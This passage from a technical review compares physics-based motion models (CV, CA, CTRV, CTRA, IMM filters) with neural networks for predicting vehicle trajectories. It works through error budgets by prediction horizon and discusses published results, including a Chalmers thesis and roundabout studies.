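The filter can repeat the prediction step without new measurements until it reaches the desired horizon. The x and y part of the covariance matrix P then defines an ellipse around the predicted position. The ellipse's axes point in the directions of largest and smallest expected error, and their lengths are proportional to the square roots of the variances in those directions.

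Consider a car going straight at 15 m/s, with uncertainties of 0.1 metres in position, 0.3 m/s in speed, 0.5 m/s² in acceleration, 0.02 radians in heading and 0.05 radians per second in turn rate. If these errors are independent and there is no process noise, the uncertainty after one second is

along the road: √(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.25²) = 0.40 m

across the road: √(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.375²) = 0.49 m.

The last term in the first line is half the acceleration error, and the last term in the second line is half the speed times the turn-rate error. An ellipse that contains the true position 95 percent of the time extends 2.45 standard deviations in each direction, which is 1.0 metre ahead and behind and 1.2 metres to each side. Process noise makes the ellipse larger.

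The 95 percent figure holds only if Q and R are realistic and the errors follow a normal distribution. With a large heading error, the possible positions form a curved band that an ellipse describes poorly. A badly tuned covariance can also distort a comparison between models. Andersson and Lundberg used a score that combines errors in position, speed and heading with the tracker's uncertainty, and adds penalties for lost and false tracks. Lower scores are better. With two cars crossing at constant speed and process noise set by hand, CTRA scored 0.56 and a model with constant acceleration in x and y scored 0.90. When they ignored the uncertainties, CTRA scored 0.60 and the other model 0.59. The state estimates were about equally good, and CTRA's apparent advantage came from its smaller covariance.

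### When a richer model does worse

Estimating one more variable can add more error than it removes. With the earlier sensor, which has 5 centimetres of noise at 10 Hz, a CV prediction that extends the last two positions one second ahead has a random error of 0.74 metres. If the car is braking at 2 m/s², CV also overshoots by 1.1 metres. A CA prediction from the last three positions has no such overshoot, but its random error is 7.4 metres. CV is clearly better here, even though CA describes the braking correctly. This kind of noise may also be why CA did far worse than CV in a 2026 test on Argoverse 2.

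A filter reduces the noise but can't remove the trade-off. *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026) similarly reports that CV performs poorly under abrupt acceleration, CA can build up sideways errors, and constant-turn models can be less accurate on straights.

Estimation is hardest for a newly detected vehicle, because the filter has had no time to estimate anything beyond position. *Observable dynamics* starts all unmeasured values at zero. If the sensor measures speed but not acceleration or turn rate, the first CTRA prediction is therefore identical to a CV prediction, and the two diverge as measurements come in. A filter that starts with the wrong speed needs time to correct it. Barth and Franke found this in *Tracking Oncoming and Turning Vehicles at Intersections*, using a stereo camera that took 25 images per second. Their tracker's root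 mean squared speed error was 1.07 m/s over a whole simulated sequence, and 0.40 m/s with the first ten images (0.4 seconds) excluded.

### Switching between models

An interacting multiple-model (IMM) filter runs several filters and keeps a probability for each. At every measurement, it first mixes their previous estimates, using fixed probabilities that a vehicle switches from one type of motion to another. Each filter then predicts and corrects as usual. The IMM filter raises the probability of the filters whose predictions fitted the measurement well, and outputs the average of the filters' new estimates, weighted by their updated probabilities.

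Barth and Franke combined two filters in this way in 2010 to track cars turning at intersections. One used CTRA with low process noise, for steady driving. The other held the rate of change of the turn rate constant and had more process noise, so it could follow a car starting to turn. They had found earlier that the second model, used alone, improved tracking in turns but made the filter unstable on straights because measurement outliers affected it more.

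They set the probability of staying in the steady mode from one image to the next at 98 percent, and that of staying in the turning mode at 90 percent. Suppose the steady mode has a probability of 90 percent when a car starts to turn, and each new image fits the turning mode ten times better than the steady mode. The probability of the turning mode then rises from 10 to 55 percent after one image and to 91 percent after two, which takes 0.08 seconds.

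The main test used computer-generated images, for which the true motion is known. A car approached at about 10 m/s and turned sharply left about 15 metres in front of the camera. The test compared the IMM filter with a single hand-tuned CTRA filter. The two performed equally well while the car went straight, but the CTRA filter lagged when the turn began.

| Error over the sequence | Single CTRA filter | IMM filter |
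|---|---|---|
| Turn rate (root mean squared) | 0.107 rad/s | 0.044 rad/s |
| Corners of the vehicle box (average) | 0.72 m | 0.49 m |

At 10 m/s, the turn-rate errors correspond to sideways position errors of about 0.54 and 0.22 metres after one second. The IMM filter's predicted path for the next second began to bend as soon as the manoeuvre started, and 0.4 seconds later it clearly showed a left turn. Trackers normally guard against faulty measurements by discarding those far from the prediction, but at the start of a sharp turn this can remove all of them. Barth and Franke therefore raised the rejection limit whenever necessary to keep at least half of the measured points. They also tracked real cars at intersections but reported no error figures for those scenes.

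Later studies found smaller or less consistent gains. Törő and colleagues simulated single runs with one radar measurement per second. On a route with many turns, an IMM filter combining CV with a constant-turn model had a position error of 7.4 metres, compared with 4.9 for the constant-turn filter alone and 24.1 for CV alone. On a straighter route, the IMM filter was best, with an error of 8.4 metres, compared with 12.1 for the constant-turn filter and 29.2 for CV. On real lidar detections from nuScenes, Liu and colleagues replaced a tracker's usual motion models with an IMM filter of CV, CA, CTRV and CTRA. The tracker's overall accuracy score rose from 73.1 to 73.6, and its score for cars from 86.3 to 86.4. That score mainly counts missed, false and confused tracks, so it might not reflect an improvement in the estimated turn rate.

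Andersson and Lundberg's results show where the gain comes from (lower scores are again better). They tuned the filters separately for the first two scenarios and kept the third, a long drive, out of the tuning.

| Scenario | Constant acceleration in x and y | CTRA | IMM of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, stop and go | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Roundabout | 2.24 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Unseen mixed drive | 3.55 | 1.54 | 1.45 |

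Most of the improvement comes from using CTRA, and adding the second model helps only a little. That small gain also depends on the switching probabilities. When Andersson and Lundberg set these by hand, the IMM filter scored 1.53 on the unseen drive, practically the same as CTRA alone. In another multi-vehicle roundabout test, three CTRA filters that differed only in process noise scored 1.338 when combined, compared with 1.345 for the IMM filter with two different motion models. A CTRA baseline may therefore get most of the benefit of switching by changing how quickly its filter reacts, although this result comes from one simulated scenario.

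## Why the error grows with the prediction horizon

A CTRA prediction goes wrong either because the starting state was inaccurate or because the driver moved the pedals or the steering wheel after the prediction. In ordinary driving, inaccurate starting values cause most of the error in the first second. After several seconds, the driver's later actions matter more because the errors they cause grow with a higher power of time.

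### An error budget

If a car is driving straight and its speed estimate is wrong by δv, the position error after t seconds is δv·t. An acceleration error δa causes a speed error of δa·t, which accumulates into a position error of ½δa·t². Even if the starting state is perfect, errors grow when the driver changes the acceleration at a steady rate j, called the jerk. After t seconds the predicted acceleration is wrong by jt, the speed by ½jt² and the position by jt³/6.

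Sideways errors follow the same pattern. Heading takes the place of speed, turn rate takes the place of acceleration, and everything is multiplied by v. If δθ is the heading error, δω the turn-rate error and α the rate at which the driver changes the turn rate, then

error along the road = δv·t + ½δa·t² + jt³/6

error across the road = v (δθ·t + ½δω·t² + αt³/6)

as long as the heading changes by only a few degrees. An error in the starting position stays the same size, so it is left out here. The table applies the formulas to a car at 15 m/s. The sizes of the errors are illustrative, and the last row assumes that they are independent, so it adds their squares.

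| Cause | Grows with | 0.5 s | 1 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed wrong by 0.3 m/s | t | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 0.90 m |
| Heading wrong by 1 degree | t | 0.13 m | 0.26 m | 0.79 m |
| Acceleration wrong by 0.5 m/s² | t² | 0.06 m | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| Turn rate wrong by 0.02 rad/s | t² | 0.04 m | 0.15 m | 1.35 m |
| Acceleration changes by 1 m/s² every second | t³ | 0.02 m | 0.17 m | 4.5 m |
| Turn rate changes by 0.05 rad/s every second | t³ | 0.02 m | 0.13 m | 3.4 m |
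| All six combined | | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 6.3 m |

A perfect sensor would remove the errors in the first four rows, cutting the combined error from 0.54 to 0.21 metres at one second, but only from 6.3 to 5.6 metres at three seconds. Better tracking therefore helps mainly at short horizons. In this example, the driver's changes contribute more error than the starting errors after about 1.8 seconds.

If the car is driving straight at constant speed, the same starting errors put the CTRA prediction off by 2.9 metres after three seconds and the CV prediction off by 1.2 metres.

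The t³ growth lasts only as long as the driver keeps changing the controls. A jerk of 1 m/s³ produces 3 m/s² of braking after three seconds, and most drivers would have stopped pressing the brake harder by then. After that, the model's acceleration is wrong by a fixed amount and the error grows more like t².

Jerk is even harder to estimate from noisy positions than acceleration, so adding it to the model would not solve the problem. With 5 centimetres of independent noise in each position, differencing gives a jerk error of 1.8 m/s³ at two positions per second, which is more than the jerk in the table, and 224 m/s³ at ten. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates which degree of polynomial best fits trajectories of different durations in the Argoverse and Waymo recordings. Its fit error is the smallest displacement error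 that a perfect predictor could achieve with a given type of curve. A cubic curve may fit three seconds of recorded driving very well, but a predictor would need to know the coefficients in advance to match that fit.

### Why intentions barely show in the first second

A driver changes a car's position only indirectly. The pedals change its acceleration, which takes time to change its speed and then its position. The steering wheel changes the turn rate, which takes time to change the heading and then the sideways position. Two integrations therefore separate the controls from the position, and each one delays and smooths the effect.

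Suppose a driver at 15 m/s turns the wheel so that the turn rate rises by 0.1 radians per second every second. The car is 3 centimetres to the side of its old path after half a second, 25 centimetres after one second and 2 metres after two. The driver may have decided to turn well before the deviation becomes large, but a prediction that ignores the decision is still nearly right for the first second.

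A car's mass keeps its accelerations small. An ordinary car's engine can add perhaps 3 m/s², and the tyres limit braking and cornering to about 8 m/s² on dry asphalt. A driver using all of that grip could move the car at most 4 metres from its CV position in one second, but up to 36 metres in three seconds, which is wider than almost any road. Some planners use a bound of this kind instead of a single predicted path. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) plans drone flights that avoid everywhere an obstacle could reach at its maximum speed. Applied to cars in neighbouring lanes, such a bound soon leaves no free road.

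Emergency braking is the main exception to the inertia argument. If a driver goes from cruising to 8 m/s² of braking within 0.4 seconds, the car is 2.6 metres behind its CTRA position one second after the braking starts. *DEMO* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recommends physics models for horizons of up to two seconds and lists sudden braking and emergency manoeuvres among those models' strengths. That is reasonable once the tracker has measured the braking, but a CTRA prediction made in the second before it starts gives no sign of it.

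### Errors that remain when the controls are known

An experiment by Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), described in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, shows how much of the error comes from not knowing the driver's future actions. They drove a Nissan Leaf with a satellite and inertial positioning unit accurate to about a centimetre. At 0.1-second intervals, they started three vehicle models from the measured state and simulated the next five seconds. They gave the models the steering angles and speed changes recorded during those five seconds, so the simulations did not depend on predicting what the driver would do.

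One of the three models was a kinematic bicycle model, which ignores tyre slip. The other two calculated the sideways tyre forces, one with a linear formula and the other with a more detailed nonlinear one. The table gives the root mean squared sideways errors of the kinematic and linear models over the five-second predictions.

| Manoeuvre | Kinematic | Linear tyre forces |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, sideways acceleration 1.5 m/s² | 0.41 m | 0.06 m |
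| Circle, 4 m/s² | 1.21 m | 0.30 m |
| Circle, 6 m/s² | 2.94 m | 0.46 m |
| Slowing from 16 m/s, roundabout, speeding up again | 0.83 m | 0.14 m |

The kinematic model predicted too tight a circle because a real car turns less than its steering angle implies when the tyres slip. CTRA would avoid most of this error on a steady circle, since it starts from the measured turn rate instead of the steering angle. The nonlinear tyre model did slightly worse than the linear one in the hardest cornering. Aertssen and colleagues attribute this partly to its tyre parameters, which were based on the same friction in every test.

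When the controls are known, a simple tyre model stays accurate to within decimetres for five seconds, even through a roundabout. CTRA lacks this information. If a car enters a roundabout at 5 m/s and follows a circle with a radius of 12 metres, a CTRA prediction made just before the driver turns the wheel is off by 9 metres after three seconds and 23 metres after five. A more detailed vehicle model would hardly reduce this error.

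### What the starting state leaves out

Two cars can have the same speed, heading, turn rate and acceleration while one approaches a green light and the other a red one. CTRA predicts the same path for both. Physics models typically can't anticipate changes that belong to a manoeuvre, such as slowing down before a turn and accelerating out of it, or changes with an outside cause, such as a slower vehicle in front (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014, *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles*).

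The resulting errors are easy to calculate for simple cases. In each row below, CTRA starts from a perfect estimate, and the driver begins to act at the moment of prediction. All the cars start at 15 m/s except the one waiting at the light.

| What happens next | Error after 1 s | Error after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| A bend of 75 m radius ends and the driver straightens the wheel over one second | 0.5 m | 9.4 m |
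| A light turns red or a car ahead slows, and the driver's braking builds up to 3 m/s² over one second | 0.5 m | 9.5 m |
| The driver begins a five-second lane change | 0.2 m | 2.8 m |
| A light turns green and a waiting car's acceleration builds up to 2 m/s² over one second | 0.3 m | 6.3 m |

None of these errors is larger than half a metre after one second. After three seconds, most of them are longer than a car.

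An initially correct acceleration can also cause errors later. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² until it reaches the 50 km/h limit, just under two seconds later, and then holds its speed. CTRA keeps the acceleration constant indefinitely, while CV leaves it out. After three seconds, the position error is 1 metre for CTRA and 8 metres for CV. After eight seconds, CTRA predicts a speed of 94 km/h and a position 37 metres too far ahead, while CV's predicted position is 27 metres short.

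*Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* (2022) measured such errors in real traffic, though for CV rather than CTRA. For predictions three seconds ahead, the average position error was over 10 feet (3 metres) and the average heading error was over 11 degrees. A full turn at a junction changes the heading by about 90 degrees, so an average of 11 degrees probably combines many small errors with a few very large ones.

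### A lane change extrapolated into a circle

CTRA can predict a lane change worse than CV does, even from a perfect starting state. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) simulates a lane change in which the car moves 4 metres sideways within five seconds. The car's path curves first towards the new lane and then back the other way to line up with it.

A sideways acceleration shaped like one full sine wave reproduces this movement. It peaks at 1.0 m/s² after 1.25 seconds and reaches the same value in the opposite direction after 3.75 seconds. At 15 m/s, the peak turn rate is 0.067 radians (3.8 degrees) per second. This is realistic, since a lane change simulated in *Time-to-Collision-Aware Lane-Change Strategy Based on Potential Field and Cubic Polynomial* (2023) reached 2.7 degrees per second. The table gives the sideways errors of both models, again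 with a perfect starting state.

| Moment of prediction | After 1 s: CTRA, CV | After 2 s: CTRA, CV | After 3 s: CTRA, CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the lane change | 0.2 m, 0.2 m | 1.2 m, 1.2 m | 2.8 m, 2.8 m |
| Turn rate peaks towards the new lane | 0.1 m, 0.4 m | 0.8 m, 1.2 m | 3.3 m, 1.2 m |
| Halfway | 0.2 m, 0.2 m | 1.2 m, 1.2 m | 2.8 m, 2.8 m |
| Turn rate peaks the other way | 0.1 m, 0.4 m | 0.8 m, 1.2 m | 2.5 m, 2.0 m |

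At the first peak, CTRA treats the curve as the beginning of a circle with a radius of 224 metres. It predicts that after three seconds the car will be 7.2 metres to the left of its original line, almost two lanes over. The real car is 3.9 metres over by then and has nearly finished the lane change. CV keeps the heading from the moment of prediction and puts the car at 2.8 metres, short of the lane centre but in the correct lane. At the second peak, CTRA errs in the opposite direction and predicts that the car will drift most of the way back to its old lane.

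For horizons up to about two seconds, CTRA predicts better than CV at both peaks. At the first peak, it falls behind CV only after roughly 2.2 seconds, so a comparison at a single horizon could favour either model. At the start and halfway through, the turn rate is zero and the two models give identical predictions.

Sharper lane changes make the overshoot larger, since the error is proportional to the peak sideways acceleration if the shape and duration stay the same. In the open-road tests of *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), human drivers generally reached higher peak sideways speeds and accelerations than assistance systems, and their lane changes varied more. A delay in the turn-rate estimate would increase the error further, because CTRA would keep predicting a turn after the driver had begun to straighten the car.

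### Is one second the right limit?

Lefèvre and colleagues restrict physics models to horizons of less than a second, and many later papers repeat some version of this limit. Others allow longer horizons. *MixNet* (2022), a paper on autonomous racing, considers physics models suitable for up to two seconds if vehicles don't influence each other.

*PRIDE*, a 2004 paper by Schlenoff, Ajot and Madhavan at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also reported a two-second limit. It described a two-level prediction system for unmanned ground vehicles. The lower level used an extended Kalman filter to calculate where an object would probably be. In a simulator, its predictions were reasonable within that limit and too uncertain to be useful beyond it.

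For longer horizons, Schlenoff and colleagues added an estimate of drivers' intentions, which the filter lacked. The upper level gave each vehicle 15 possible actions by combining five options for changing speed with three for lane choice. Each action had a penalty, for example for driving too close to another vehicle, breaking the speed limit or changing lanes, and actions with lower penalties received higher probabilities. This level predicted only approximate locations, up to ten seconds ahead, and did not yet cover intersections.

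Madhavan and Schlenoff (2005), in *The Effect of Process Models on Short-Term Prediction of Moving Objects*, then used field data from autonomous vehicles on rugged ground to examine how the choice of kinematic model affects the filter's predicted position and orientation. They explained that the method suits short horizons because it does not account for roads or traffic signs and assumes that nothing influences the object's path. The NIST work supports the reasoning behind the budget, but results from a simulator and rough terrain provide little evidence for the exact limit in traffic. "Short-term" was also loosely defined. Kootbally, Schlenoff and Madhavan (2007) later described the two levels as predicting tenths of seconds and whole seconds ahead.

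In the budget above, the combined error reaches half a metre just before one second, 1 metre at 1.4 seconds and 2 metres at 1.9 seconds. The one-second and two-second limits are therefore compatible if they stand for different tolerances. Half a metre matters when a car passes another in a narrow lane, whereas 2 metres may be acceptable for judging whether a distant car is relevant. *Empirical Comparison of Predictive Models for Mobile Agents* (Henninger and Madhavan, 2004) compared an extended Kalman filter, a neural network and dead reckoning in a simulation, and reported their performance at increasing levels of error tolerance.

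"Good for one second" can also mean that a physics model is about as accurate as neural networks up to that horizon, as CV was in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022). This doesn't show whether the physics model is accurate enough for the task, since both predictors could be too inaccurate.

The driving situation also affects how quickly the error grows. With the budget's speed and heading errors, a constant-velocity (CV) prediction for a car cruising on a straight road is off by 1 metre after 2.5 seconds. If the car brakes suddenly at 8 m/s², the prediction is off by 1 metre after 0.7 seconds, even with a perfect starting state.

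## At which horizons the physics model is more accurate

Finding the crossover horizon, beyond which a neural network is more accurate on average than a physics model, requires comparing errors at several horizons, including some below one second. Many studies start at two or three seconds or use CV as their only physics model. *Fusion of Human Context for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Armgren and Kupferschmied, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology advised by the automotive supplier Aptiv, compares CV, CA, CTRV and CTRA with a transformer-based network at eight horizons from 0.44 to 3.5 seconds. CTRA was the most accurate at 0.44 seconds, and the network was the most accurate at the other seven horizons.

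### The Chalmers experiment

Four drivers recorded about 17 hours of driving in Gothenburg during one week in winter. The car logged its speed, turn rate, acceleration, steering torque, both pedals and the turn indicator. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked where the driver was looking. The task was to predict this car's path without a map, radar or any information about other traffic.

Armgren and Kupferschmied used 80 percent of the samples for training and 20 percent for validation, then tested on 40,520 samples from a separate day of driving. The whole dataset has about eight samples per second of driving, so the test set probably covers only an hour and a half, and neighbouring samples overlap almost completely.

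The network receives one second of vehicle motion and three seconds of driver signals. It outputs four possible paths, each with a confidence value. For every future point, it predicts an acceleration and a rate of change of curvature. A kinematic bicycle model converts these into positions, starting from the car's current speed and curvature.

The comparison uses only the network's highest-confidence path, so the network gets no advantage from predicting four. That path's average error on the test day was 0.371 metres. Picking the most accurate of the four afterwards would have reduced the error to 0.292 metres.

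### Errors from 0.44 to 3.5 seconds

The table gives the mean displacement error in metres on the test day.

| Horizon | CV | CA | CTRV | CTRA | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 s | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 0.88 s | 0.164 | 0.136 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| 1.31 s | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.194 | 0.118 |
| 1.75 s | 0.639 | 0.548 | 0.456 | 0.363 | 0.207 |
| 2.19 s | 0.987 | 0.860 | 0.720 | 0.596 | 0.335 |
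| 2.62 s | 1.405 | 1.245 | 1.048 | 0.896 | 0.505 |
| 3.06 s | 1.889 | 1.704 | 1.438 | 1.268 | 0.723 |
| 3.50 s | 2.438 | 2.235 | 1.892 | 1.714 | 0.992 |

CTRA's error is 9 millimetres smaller than the network's at 0.44 seconds and 2 centimetres larger at 0.88 seconds. The network makes no predictions between these horizons, so the point where the errors cross has to be interpolated. Linear interpolation puts the crossover at 0.57 seconds, and assuming that each error grows as a power of time puts it at 0.65 seconds. Both methods give an error of only about 4 centimetres at the crossover. At one second, power-law interpolation gives an error of about 11 centimetres for CTRA and 8 for the network.

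The choice of baseline determines whether there is a crossover. The network was more accurate than CV and CA at every horizon in the table, but CTRV was more accurate than the network by one millimetre at the first. If Armgren and Kupferschmied had tested only CV, they would have concluded that the network was more accurate at every horizon.

The paper describes the physics models as competitive at very short horizons, with errors that grow rapidly after about 1.5 seconds. For CTRA, the gap opens earlier than this suggests, since the network's error is already 39 percent lower at 1.31 seconds. From 1.75 seconds onwards, the network's error is a nearly constant 42 to 44 percent lower than CTRA's, although the gap in metres keeps growing.

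### Why the network is behind at first

The network has motion equations built in and starts from the same measured speed as CTRA, so it could in principle match CTRA at 0.44 seconds. But it must predict the acceleration and curvature, whereas CTRA takes its acceleration and turn rate directly from the measurements. An acceleration error of 0.3 m/s² shifts the position by ½ × 0.3 × 0.44² = 0.029 metres, which equals the network's mean error at that horizon.

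The bicycle model makes this harder because it updates the speed first and then moves the car at the new speed for the whole step. If it takes one step per predicted point, as the equations in the thesis indicate, each step lasts 0.44 seconds. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² has slowed to 14.1 m/s by the end of the first step. The model moves it 6.18 metres, but the real car covers 6.37 metres because it was faster for most of that time. Predicting the correct acceleration would therefore produce a position error of 0.19 metres. To get the position right, the network has to learn to predict only half the true braking in the first step, and even an error of 0.15 m/s² in that prediction shifts the position by 0.029 metres. Curvature has the same problem, because the model moves the car along the heading it has at the end of the step.

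Training also put little weight on the first point. The training score adds twice the final error to the average error over all eight points, so a centimetre of error at 3.5 seconds raises the score 17 times as much as a centimetre at 0.44 seconds. A different weighting might well remove the network's 9-millimetre deficit at the first point.

### Results by manoeuvre

Armgren and Kupferschmied sorted the test samples by the direction from the car to its position 3.5 seconds later. A direction within 2 degrees of straight ahead counts as straight, and one 15 degrees or more from straight ahead counts as a heavy turn. The errors below, in metres, are averages over all eight horizons, so they don't show whether CTRA's early lead holds in every type of driving.

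| Manoeuvre | Share of test | CV | CA | CTRV | CTRA | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | 12.8% | 0.031 | 0.223 | 0.031 | 0.223 | 0.025 |
| Straight | 55.3% | 0.758 | 0.600 | 0.745 | 0.590 | 0.352 |
| Light left turn | 14.3% | 1.659 | 1.458 | 1.040 | 0.850 | 0.533 |
| Heavy left turn | 1.2% | 3.153 | 2.964 | 1.476 | 1.356 | 0.824 |
| Light right turn | 14.1% | 1.582 | 1.494 | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.497 |
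| Heavy right turn | 2.2% | 3.085 | 3.045 | 1.120 | 1.013 | 0.760 |

CTRA is the best physics model in every row except standstill. Its advantage over CV comes from the acceleration on straights and mostly from the turn rate in heavy turns. Measured in metres, the network's gains are particularly large in turns, as the thesis says, but its relative gain over CTRA is 40 percent on straights, 39 percent in heavy left turns and only 25 percent in heavy right turns.

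For stationary cars, CTRA did seven times worse than CV, with a mean error of 0.223 metres over the whole prediction and 0.556 metres at the end. A constant acceleration of 0.09 m/s² reproduces both figures, so CTRA was probably extrapolating a small leftover acceleration for cars that did not move. A sensor offset or a road slope of about 1 percent would be enough to cause this. Setting the acceleration to zero when the car is stationary would fix most of this error. If CTRA matched CV's error on stationary cars, its overall average would fall from 0.642 to 0.617 metres, and the network would still be 40 percent better.

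Armgren and Kupferschmied also counted how often the network came closer to the true path than the best of the four physics models. Choosing the best physics model after the fact, as CoverNet's physics oracle does, favours the physics side. The network still had the lower average error in 59.5 percent of samples and the lower final error in 58.2 percent.

Stationary cars account for part of the network's majority. The network had the lower average error in 95 percent of those samples, although CV was off by only 3 centimetres on average. Without stationary cars, the network's share falls to about 54 percent by average error and 53 percent by final error. On straights, the best physics model was closer at 3.5 seconds in 51.7 percent of samples. A physics model is therefore often more accurate for an individual sample, even at horizons where CTRA's mean error is much larger, but a system would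 need a way to identify the better model in advance.

### How solid the early lead is

The car had no external positioning system, so Armgren and Kupferschmied calculated the "true" path by integrating the car's own measured speed and turn rate over the following 3.5 seconds. CTRA starts from the same sensors, so a constant error in the speed reading affects the prediction and the reference equally and cancels out. At 15 m/s, a speed reading that is 2 percent too low would misplace the car by 13 centimetres after 0.44 seconds without affecting any score. This also explains why CTRA's error roughly quadruples whenever the horizon doubles, as expected from errors in acceleration and turn rate, with no sign of the linear growth that a speed error causes. *DELTA* (2026), a paper on racing cars, likewise integrates measured future speeds and turn rates, but treats the result as another predictor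 with its own errors.

Another reason for caution is that Armgren and Kupferschmied smoothed the signals by running their filter forwards and then backwards through the recordings, which avoids delay but uses readings from after the moment of prediction. A system in a moving car can run the filter only forwards, which would delay the signals by nearly 0.06 seconds. If a driver's braking increases by 1 m/s² every second, the delay in the acceleration alone would shift the CTRA prediction at 0.44 seconds by 5 millimetres, more than half of CTRA's lead. The network would presumably lose some accuracy too.

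The thesis gives no confidence interval for the 9-millimetre figure, which comes from one car model, one city and one day of testing. Several figures in its text also disagree with its tables. In the text, the network's average error is 37 percent below CTRA's, but the table values of 0.371 and 0.642 metres give 42 percent. The share of predictions that miss by more than 1 metre at the end is 66.4 percent for CTRA and 43.6 percent for the network in the text, but 57.2 and 34.7 percent in the table. The tables are probably right, because their average errors match the errors at the eight separate horizons and their miss rates match the results by manoeuvre. None of these discrepancies changes which predictor is more accurate.

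The driver data is the largest obstacle to applying the result to other vehicles, because a car can't measure another vehicle's pedals or steering torque. When Armgren and Kupferschmied set all the driver signals to zero, the network's average error on the validation set rose from 0.44 to 0.63 metres. Removing only the gaze data raised it to 0.47 metres. These increases overstate the value of the signals, because the network had learned to rely on them. A version trained without gaze data did only about 2 percent worse on the test day. Even so, the pedals and steering torque clearly matter, because they show what the driver is doing before the car's motion changes.

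A network that predicts other vehicles would lack this advantage, which should move the crossover to a longer horizon. But CTRA's starting state would also be much less accurate, which should have the opposite effect. Measuring the net effect requires tests on observed vehicles.

### Earlier results on observed vehicles

The best-known older comparison by horizon uses NGSIM freeway traffic. *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications* (Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues, 2019) collected published results for seven networks and a Kalman filter with a CV model. The table shows the root mean squared error in metres for CV and three of the networks. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a type of recurrent network.

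| Horizon | CV | Single LSTM (2017) | Two LSTMs, for target lane and path (2018) | GRIP, a graph network (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 2 s | 1.78 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| 3 s | 3.13 | 3.76 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 4 s | 4.78 | 5.97 | 4.06 | 2.62 |
| 5 s | 6.68 | 9.01 | 5.79 | 3.60 |

Six of the seven networks were more accurate than CV at all five horizons, so CV could have been more accurate than these six only at horizons shorter than one second. The single LSTM was as accurate as CV at one second but less accurate at longer horizons, and its error at five seconds was 35 percent larger than CV's. A learned predictor is therefore not always more accurate at long horizons. The ranking of the networks also changed with the horizon. GRIP was the most accurate of the seven at five seconds but the second least accurate at one second, where the pair of LSTMs was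 the most accurate.

These numbers come from separate papers, and Mozaffari and colleagues took the CV results from the GRIP paper, so a difference of 1 centimetre between CV and the single LSTM means little. The comparison also leaves out CTRA. Its turn rate would add little on freeways, but its acceleration could help in NGSIM's stop-and-go traffic.

Zyner, Worrall and Nebot (2018) did include CTRA in *Naturalistic Driver Intention and Path Prediction using Recurrent Neural Networks*. They used a parked car's laser scanners to record nearly 24,000 vehicles at five roundabouts in Sydney, then trained their network on four roundabouts and tested it on the fifth. Each prediction started when a vehicle crossed the entrance line, and the network received only the last 0.56 seconds of the vehicle's track. The table gives mean errors in metres, with the network's errors calculated for the path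 to which it assigned the highest probability.

| Vehicles and horizon | CV | CTRV | CTRA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight on, 1.2 s | 1.50 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.17 |
| Turning left, 1.2 s | 3.05 | 2.18 | 2.25 | 1.70 |
| Turning right, 2.8 s | 8.80 | 10.59 | 9.76 | 3.28 |
| All, 2.8 s | 6.34 | 7.98 | 8.03 | 4.00 |

The network was more accurate than every physics model in all four rows, so any crossover came before 1.2 seconds. CTRA was worse than CV for vehicles going straight on and for right turns, which in Australia go most of the way around the roundabout's island. The turn rate measured at the entrance does little to predict the turn that follows.

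CTRA's errors here are more than ten times those in the Chalmers test, where it was off by 0.19 metres after 1.31 seconds. Zyner and colleagues used unfiltered tracks of other people's cars, with visible jumps in position, and predicted at the moment drivers start to steer around the island. The Chalmers test used a car's measurements of its own motion, and that car mostly drove straight. These differences matter far more than the difference in prediction horizon, 1.2 versus 1.31 seconds.

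How a network is trained can also determine whether it is more accurate than the physics model. One of the recurrent networks in the Sydney study was trained to predict only the next time step, 0.08 seconds ahead, and repeated this to produce longer paths. After 1.2 seconds, its mean error for vehicles going straight on was 7.13 metres, more than three times CTRA's. In *An Approach to Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using Automatically Generated Traffic Maps*, also from 2018, the map-based method's error grew linearly with distance or time from the start of the prediction, while the constant yaw rate and acceleration model's error grew faster.

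### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies report errors at horizons of one second or less. *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (Chao, Haß and colleagues, 2026) uses about 90 minutes of roadside-sensor recordings of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists at an intersection in Munich. It trains separate LSTMs for each horizon from one to five seconds. One of its two physics baselines is a Kalman filter with the Singer model, a version of constant acceleration in which the acceleration gradually fades.

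At one second, the filter's average error was 0.31 metres, compared with 0.34 metres for a plain LSTM. Two LSTMs trained with an extra penalty for predictions far from a lane centre had errors of 0.29 and 0.28 metres. The plain LSTM therefore became more accurate than the filter between one and two seconds, and the other two probably did so before one second. Like the Chalmers result, these estimates depend on differences of a few centimetres, and Chao and colleagues trained each network only once.

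The plain LSTM may be less accurate because it has no motion equations and has to learn from examples that a car's position follows from its speed. In *X-TRACK* (2025), adding motion equations to a network for highway traffic reduced its error by up to 79 percent at one second and by about 32 percent at five. Weighting towards late points can't explain the plain LSTM's deficit, since its training for this test covered only one second.

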